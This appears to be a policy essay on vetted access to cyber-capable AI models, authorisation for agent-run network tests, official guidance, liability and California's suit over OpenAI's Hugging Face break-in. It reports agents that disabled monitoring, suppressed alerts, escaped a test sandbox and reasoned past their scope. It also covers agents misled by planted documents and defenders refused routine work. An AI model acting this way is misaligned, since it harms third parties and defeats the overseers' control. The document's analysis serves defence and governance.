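| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | The same, plus background checks and evidence of real testing work |
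| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models with fewer safeguards, for defensive work | Identity, account security and legal attestations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Models trained specially for security research | The same, plus a need for advanced work |

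An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can submit an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research. The consultant in the scan example would need separate approval to test clients' networks.

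Anthropic forbids even approved customers from using Claude for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. It also keeps these customers' data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue removes the outer classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as ones for gaining extra rights on a machine, removing the classifiers made almost no difference. Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with them and 2.0% without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

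OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. It delayed the model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released a version of Astra called GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. In a test of remote exploits, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused them all even with Blue access, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI monitors the use of GPT-6 Cyber and checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. OpenAI has also refined safeguards in both tiers against attacks on industrial controls and safety-critical systems, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber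 After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026).

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research, and attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. Scientists without vetted access therefore seem to lose little. For cybersecurity, the company lists only the Mythos scores, so readers can't tell how much an unvetted defender loses.

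### What a check beforehand gains

An agent that can't distinguish honest testers from liars helps both at the same rate, so the share of honest testers it refuses and the share of liars it helps add up to 100%. Vetting can reduce this total because the service knows which accounts have passed.

OpenAI's completion rates give a rough idea of how much. Suppose that every honest tester has GPT-5.6-Cyber and every attacker has only the public version of Sol. The service then fails 5% of the honest requests and helps with 1.5% of the attackers' requests, for a total of 6.5%. In reality, some honest testers don't get access and some attackers do. If *h* is the share of honest requests that come through vetted accounts, and *a* is the share of attackers' requests that do, the total is:

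1 − 0.935 × (*h* − *a*)

The 0.935 is the difference between the two completion rates. With invented values of 60% for *h* and 2% for *a*, the total is about 46%. Honest testers fail to get help about 42% of the time, which accounts for most of the total, and attackers get help about 3% of the time. If attackers passed the checks as often as honest testers, the total would return to 100% and vetting would achieve nothing. The calculation assumes that both groups make requests like those in OpenAI's test.

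False refusals are a problem for defenders. Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found in its own tests that Fable's safeguards interrupted routine security work that wouldn't help an attacker (*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 2026).

Vetting also makes it harder for a banned attacker to return, because they need another identity and not just another email address. Tying accounts to an identity also provides the kind of link between them that Sun and colleagues found missing when attackers split a task across many accounts.

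Early access can also give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and produced working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 with the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat. These are OpenAI's own results, and independent verification is limited, according to International Business Times Australia. But Mozilla classified the Firefox flaws as high severity and began adding fixes, which supports the Firefox claim.

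### Who loses access, and who decides

People who test networks on their own can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, however good their record. A small firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. It must also provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference. These rules make it harder to invent a firm, but they also exclude honest new firms. Students can apply for Defense Access, but it doesn't cover exploit development, which they may need to learn for work.

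Nationality can also matter. Researchers in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can't legitimately use the programme. Export controls also made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic announced that it had restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government approved. The government's role in reviewing Specialized Access may also deter a foreign electricity company that doesn't want to describe its weak points to US officials.

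OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, according to its *Daybreak*. The subsidy helps organisations that can't afford the models, but not people who can't pass the checks.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that selective access has created a new centre of power in cybersecurity, and that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its own product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2, while outside companies can't yet get approval for security products that let customers prompt the model. That limit has a good safety reason, since an unvetted customer could use such a product to plan an attack, but Anthropic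 also has a commercial interest in the rules because it is setting them for companies that may compete with it.

Users also give up privacy. Fable's 30-day data retention applies to Mythos by default, and the verification programme normally requires human review of sessions that automated monitors flag. A security firm's sessions may describe unfixed weaknesses in its clients' systems, so the stored data would be valuable to a thief. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises the possibility of government access. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the monitoring on data stored in a customer's own infrastructure, which should reduce this risk for eligible organisations.

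OpenAI's policy on training with user data is less clear. The Hacker News reports that from 29 November OpenAI planned to train on Daybreak Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if users had switched off the usual training setting. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a CyberScoop report that customers could continue to opt out. The two reports may be about different kinds of account.

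### Stolen and resold access

An attacker who steals an account also gets whatever trust its owner has earned. In its report of 16 November 2026, Google describes a growing market for stolen access to AI models. Its security firm Mandiant investigated several cases in which attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and used the models at the companies' expense. Help Net Security reports that the charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst. Underground shops that Google calls "LLM Mixers" resell access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

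Attackers can also use stolen keys to pay for the models that search for more keys. Amazon found this when it recorded attackers' agents on its decoy systems in October and November, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

Nothing in these reports indicates that the thieves got vetted access. An ordinary stolen account still has the ordinary safeguards, so it mainly hides the attacker and saves him money. A vetted account would be worth more, so both companies protect such accounts more strictly. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts programmers' requests only from approved networks.

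Anthropic allows Defense Access customers to connect with keys that last up to seven days until 15 December, when it stops allowing long-lived keys in this tier. The seven-day limit restricts how long a stolen key works, but a week may be more than an attacker needs. In one of Google's cases, a botnet made millions of requests in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the leaked credentials it was using.

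### Attackers who don't need the restricted models

Vetting has no effect on a model that the attacker runs on his own computer. Google found an exposed server with an attack framework called exploit_agent, which was connected to several leading commercial models and to local ones. The framework studied newly released patches, wrote exploits for the flaws they fixed, and launched those exploits without a person's approval. A commercial provider can refuse such requests or ban the account, but nobody can cut off an attacker's access to a model on his own computer.

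On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about another framework, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, ARTEX has no model of its own. It can connect to Claude and GPT, but the attackers' copies that investigators examined mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

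GTG-1002 told Claude this security-testing story, but there is no baseline to show whether it made a difference. The same is true of some of the personas in Google's earlier reports.

The FBI says that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, and that attackers stole about 67,000 people's personal data from South Korean financial institutions. Infosecurity Magazine writes that in another attack, a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says this figure counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches.

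ARTEX's creator said it was only for authorised testing and removed it from GitHub on 8 October. Copies remained available, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 control panels exposed to the internet, some of which may belong to honest testers.

Vetting users therefore protects people more when the restricted models are far ahead of the best ones that anyone can get. Withholding a model from strangers may prevent an attack if no other model can do the task, but if an open model can do it nearly as well, the restriction mostly affects honest users who haven't passed the checks. Some researchers already complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with their guardrails removed, The Vanguard USA reports, citing TechCrunch. Developers could compare their models with open ones task by task and lift restrictions that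 no longer keep anything useful from attackers.

### Could a user prove permission for a particular target?

Verifying a user's identity doesn't establish that he has permission to test a particular network. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have earned genuine bug bounties from companies he also extorted, so he might have had good evidence to support an application for access. An honest consultant could also pass every check and then target the wrong network by mistyping its addresses.

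OpenAI has made its agents much better at staying within the limits they are given. In graded test runs without safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds 5.51% of the time and GPT-6 Cyber 0.07%, according to International Business Times Australia. But OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the limits as the scope "that researchers set", so a perfectly obedient agent will attack someone else's network if a researcher includes it in the scope.

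Anthropic asks for some evidence of permission. In-house and government red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A smaller testing firm can submit a redacted statement of work, the document that sets out what a client hired it to do. However, Anthropic collects this evidence at the time of application, not before each scan, and the statement of work may concern a job that ended months ago.

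OpenAI's partner programme may include defined testing scopes and logging, according to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. OpenAI also checks GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour against the user's authorisation. If the user supplies the record of that authorisation, this check could stop an agent from exceeding it but could not stop a user who lied about having it. Neither company appears to have built a way for the target's owner to confirm to the developer that the test is authorised.

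Such a system could use a scope of work, digitally signed by the owner, that names the tester, the addresses, the permitted actions and the dates. The developer would verify the signature and check that the signer controls those addresses. Software outside the model would then block connections to any other address, as it would with the capability tokens in Tallam's survey.

Some forms of this proof already exist. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider run a command to prove to Anthropic that they administer the cloud account. A consultant's client could similarly prove control of the servers they want tested. Website owners already prove control of a domain to the companies that issue security certificates, often by publishing a code at that domain.

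An intruder who had taken over an administrator's account could pass the same test, and a company may not have the right to authorise attacks on servers it rents. Requiring a signature for every change of scope would also slow down honest work. Bug bounty rules invite researchers without naming them, so the developer could check the target against the company's published rules.

Proof of permission would be much less effective at controlling exploit development than network scans. The agent's developer could require the network owner's signature before a scan. But a researcher can develop an exploit on his own copy of the software, without needing another owner's permission, and later use it on a stranger's machine without the agent. For exploit development, the agent's developer could check little besides the researcher's identity and record.

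## Who should decide what context an agent may act on, and who answers for it?

A signature from a network's owner would settle whether an agent may scan that network, but not whose instructions the agent follows during the scan, which documents it treats as true, or what it does if a machine turns out to belong to someone else. If nobody decides these things beforehand, the model decides them during the scan, based on whatever is in its context.

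### Seven decisions for one network test

Suppose a retailer hires a testing firm to look for weaknesses at 200 addresses over ten working days. The firm is the agent's operator, and one of its consultants is the user. The retailer isn't one of the agent's principals, although nobody else can authorise the scan. The firm might adopt these rules:

| Decision | Rule for this test |
|---|---|
| Who may give orders? | The firm sets the limits, and the consultant assigns tasks within them |
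| Which sources may only inform? | The retailer's documents and emails, replies from scanned machines, web pages and other agents' reports |
| Which claims need a check, and before which actions? | The retailer's consent before any scan, and its confirmation by phone before the agent exploits a weakness on a live system |
| How long does permission last? | Until day ten or until the retailer withdraws it, with a check before the agent contacts each machine |
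| Who may change lasting context? | A named manager at the firm changes the scope and the skill files, while the agent may only add findings |
| What does the firm log? | Each action, the permission behind it, and the source of any claim the agent relied on |
| What if evidence contradicts the briefing? | The agent leaves the machine alone and asks the consultant, who asks the retailer |

The agent can't take orders from the retailer's emails, even about the retailer's own network, because an intruder already inside that network could send them too. As with evidence that contradicts the briefing, the agent should let an email narrow the test but never widen it. If an email asks the agent to leave a fragile payment server alone, the agent can skip the server immediately. It should still tell the consultant, because an intruder hiding on that server would have a good reason to send the same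 email.

Permission can run out during the job. Tallam identifies three times when a system can check it. Suppose the retailer cancels the contract at the end of day six. If the firm checks only at the start, the agent keeps scanning for four more days. If it checks before each access, the scan stops at once, possibly with the work half done. If it checks only before delivering the report, nobody receives results they are no longer entitled to, but the scanning has already happened. The firm needs a check before each access and another before delivery. Tallam regards the choice as a matter of governance because it depends on how much risk and interruption an organisation will accept.

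The log needs more than a list of commands. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a record may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or an agent did it. Tallam wants a record complete enough for an independent reviewer to judge each access without rerunning the job or looking up current permissions. The reviewer would need to know who started the test, how each agent got its authority, what it accessed, and which results went into the report. If the retailer's consent later turns out to be forged, the firm can use this record to find every result that depended on that consent.

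The firm writes these rules, so they work only if the firm is honest. The retailer should decide the scope, because it has the right to consent and would suffer from a mistake. The firm can reasonably decide which documents its agent reads and who edits the skill files. The developer should set some limits that no operator can relax, because it is the only one of the three that can restrain a firm with no client.

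### What the official texts ask for

Most official texts on agents are advice. Standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are usually voluntary for companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a NIST project on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project includes tracking where prompts and data come from, so that an organisation can consider their origin before an agent acts. The project doesn't yet cover external agents from untrusted sources, such as one that a stranger sends to negotiate with the retailer's agent.

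NIST published ten principles in October after receiving more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) explains that each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should stay separate from what it decides to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten.

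The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The guide advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. Organisations that do use agents should start with lower-risk work, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The guide also tells them to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", as quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* (2026). It warns that when an attacker misuses an agent with too much access, the logs may look legitimate because the agent acted under a trusted identity.

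Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, also voluntary and from 2026, asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy in advance, make particular people responsible, and decide where a person must approve an action. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in agentic applications, including hijacked goals, abuse of identity and privileges, and poisoned memory and context. The list isn't binding, but a testing firm could use it to check its rules for gaps.

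The EU AI Act is binding law, and its duties phase in over several years. The strictest apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, allow effective human oversight, and resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. The Act classifies most systems by their use and has no separate category for agents. The recruiter's CV-scoring system, which an applicant could deceive with a hidden line, would probably count as high-risk, but an agent that tests a retailer's network probably wouldn't. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents.

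On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling agent incidents during training and evaluation, which other operators can use too. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a company should assume that agents will find its configuration mistakes, and confine the agents to a strict list of network addresses. After an incident, it should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. Before restarting, it should verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

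| Text | Binding? | What the testing firm could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's ten principles | No | A separate identity for the agent, temporary access, and records it can't alter |
| Guide by the six agencies | No | Access only to the machines, actions and dates the test needs |
| Singapore's framework | No | Named people who are responsible, and points where they must approve |
| OWASP list | No | A checklist of ways an attacker could misdirect the agent |
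| US incident practices | No | A list of permitted addresses, automatic shutdown, and a verified restart |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Logging, oversight and resistance to manipulation, as duties only if the system is high-risk |

Singapore's framework and the EU Act both rely on human approval, but in NIST's *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that approval fatigue also weakens accountability. The log then records that a person approved the action, and that person may be blamed for a decision he never really made. One remedy they mention is for the user to approve a plan for the whole job in advance. For the network test, the retailer could confirm a daily list of weaknesses that the agent may exploit.

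### Was the agent "instructed"?

The October practices define a new kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's rules or controls. (The official term is "SI control incident", because an executive order in September told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent was following an injected prompt.

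This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the agent departed from its orders by itself, but false context doesn't always fit the definition. Suppose the agent in the retail test scans a neighbouring company, and consider three possible reasons:

- The firm typed the wrong addresses. The agent did as its operator directed, so the scan was instructed, although nobody wanted it.
- A planted document ordered the agent to scan the neighbour. The scan was again instructed, this time by an adversary.
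- A planted document said only that the retailer had bought the neighbour. The document contained no order, so the scan may or may not count as instructed.

The neighbour suffers the same harm in each case, but companies that report only "uninstructed" actions might leave out many incidents caused by false context, or classify them as ordinary security breaches. The agencies ask companies to explain unsanctioned actions in their voluntary reports. Those explanations would be easier to compare if the reports had standard fields for the claim the agent relied on and who supplied it.

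The practices are voluntary, but they could affect who is held liable. National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* similarly predicts that NIST's guidance on agents will become a de facto standard. A company that ignored the advice might then find it harder to convince a court that it had been careful.

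### Dividing the responsibility

The law on AI agents is unsettled and varies between countries. In negligence cases, courts usually ask who could have foreseen the harm and who could reasonably have prevented it. In the retail test, the answers depend on where the false context came from.

If the consultant invented the retailer's consent, he is the main wrongdoer. His firm may share the responsibility if it let him start before it had seen a contract, and employers generally answer for what employees do in the course of their work. The developer's share would depend on what it could have noticed. A developer that had checked a signed scope would be easier to defend than one that had relied on whatever the consultant typed.

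If the firm entered the wrong addresses by mistake, it seems to bear most of the responsibility, since it chose the addresses and could easily have checked them. But if the agent recognised that a machine belonged to a stranger and attacked it anyway, it seems fair for the developer to answer for some of the harm, because the developer trained the agent to respond to such evidence and the firm could do little about that training.

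An outsider who plants a false document bears most of the blame, but victims often can't find him or make him pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neighbouring company loses $1 million, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the outsider, 30% to the testing firm and 10% to the developer. If each party pays only its own share and nobody finds the outsider, the neighbour recovers $400,000. Under another common rule, the neighbour can collect the full sum from any one of the responsible parties, so the firm or the developer could have to pay the outsider's share too. That rule gives both companies a stronger reason to protect their agents from planted text, but it also makes them pay for somebody else's crime, which might bankrupt a small testing firm.

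The firm and the developer can divide losses between themselves by contract, and National Law Review advises companies to review their contract terms on this and on cooperation after an incident. But the contract can't take away the neighbour's claim, because the neighbour never signed it.

Logs can help establish who did what. NIST's project would make it possible to trace an agent's action to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Such a trace is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. The person who delegated the retail test allowed a scan of 200 addresses. If a planted document added 50 more to the scan, the trace would still lead to him unless the log also recorded the document.

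A company probably can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned bad information from a chatbot rather than an action by an agent. Nobody had deceived the chatbot, so the case also gives little guidance on how to divide responsibility between a company and someone who deceives its agent.

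### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He is suing for public nuisance, a long-established legal claim against conduct that harms the public at large, and for alleged violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and neither claim requires a law specific to AI.

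California says OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company has disclosed publicly. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If that is right, it is a practical reason to keep records where an agent can't reach them.

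The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It alleges in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop report cited in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested any of these allegations. A group of 15 states had already demanded that OpenAI be more open about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

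OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar break-ins by their own models. Those reports could support OpenAI's claim that the problem is hard to avoid, but they could also help California if a court concludes that a developer should have foreseen it. Bonta already argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

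News reports describe the money at stake differently. The Associated Press says Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, while NPR mentions damages. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, but it could count violations differently. A court order may matter more to OpenAI, since Bonta wants one that would force the company to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments.

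The case probably won't settle how to divide responsibility for a deceived agent, because OpenAI was the developer, operator and user, and a false briefing wasn't the main cause of the attack. But a ruling on what was foreseeable could affect companies that brief their agents carelessly. After Anthropic's experience, a developer would find it hard to argue that internet access in a supposedly offline test was unforeseeable.

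### Fixed rules or the model's judgement?

These texts and disputes reflect a disagreement about what should control an agent. Developers such as Anthropic train their models to weigh the circumstances, and expect this judgement to cover cases that no rule anticipates. Tallam and NIST put more weight on fixed rules that software enforces whenever the agent tries to use a tool or access data. In its October text, NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

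Tallam compares permission checks with encryption on the web. Websites once encrypted only the pages they considered sensitive, but deciding which pages needed it eventually became a greater burden than encrypting everything. Tallam argues that checking every action by an agent is likewise less of a burden than deciding which ones need a check and sometimes getting it wrong. Tallam cites a system called PCAS, which tracks how an agent's actions depend on one another and enforces written policies. PCAS raised compliance with those policies from 48% to 93% across several leading models.

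Fixed rules also have a drawback, because they can block legitimate actions. Another system that Tallam cites let agents carry out 79.5% of actions on their own, referred 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%. Whether that block rate is acceptable depends on how many of the blocked actions were legitimate, which these figures don't show.

Rules also depend on facts that somebody wrote down beforehand. Suppose one of the retailer's 200 addresses belongs to a machine that controls refrigeration in a food warehouse and might crash during a scan. The contract permits the scan, so every fixed check passes. An agent with good judgement would notice what the machine does and ask before going further.

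But an agent using its own judgement can also decide to cross a limit it understands. Lu and Bengio quote the reasoning of an OpenAI agent before the Hugging Face attack. It recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." The agent couldn't have reasoned its way past a fixed list of permitted addresses. Fixed rules still depend on the software that enforces them, though, and the agents did exploit a flaw in the software that was supposed to confine them.

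Lu and Bengio propose combining the two, with a supervisory model that estimates what a proposed action would do and other checks that establish who the target is and whether the agent has permission. The harness could then allow the action, add restrictions, request a different plan, ask a person, or switch to a safer alternative. One candidate for the supervisory model is Scientist AI, a proposed system whose central model only makes predictions and has no goals of its own.

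Its training would also distinguish between someone making a claim and the claim being true. If a company states that its product is safe, the training data records only that the company made the statement. The model could likewise treat "the retailer has agreed to this scan" as something the consultant said, then estimate separately how likely it is to be true. This should help when the surrounding evidence reveals the lie, but not against a perfect forgery. Lu and Bengio describe a design and don't report tests of the combined system.

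Until such tests exist, a cautious arrangement is for fixed rules to limit what an agent may do, and for the model's judgement only to restrict it further. The agent could then refuse to scan the refrigeration controller, but no argument in its context would let it scan a 201st address. If the job needed another address, a person with the authority to add it would have to do so. This will cause some delays and false refusals.

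Like the other protections outside the model, this arrangement does little against a dishonest operator, because the operator writes the list of permitted addresses. The developer then has to rely on the model's judgement and on its own classifiers and review of the account.
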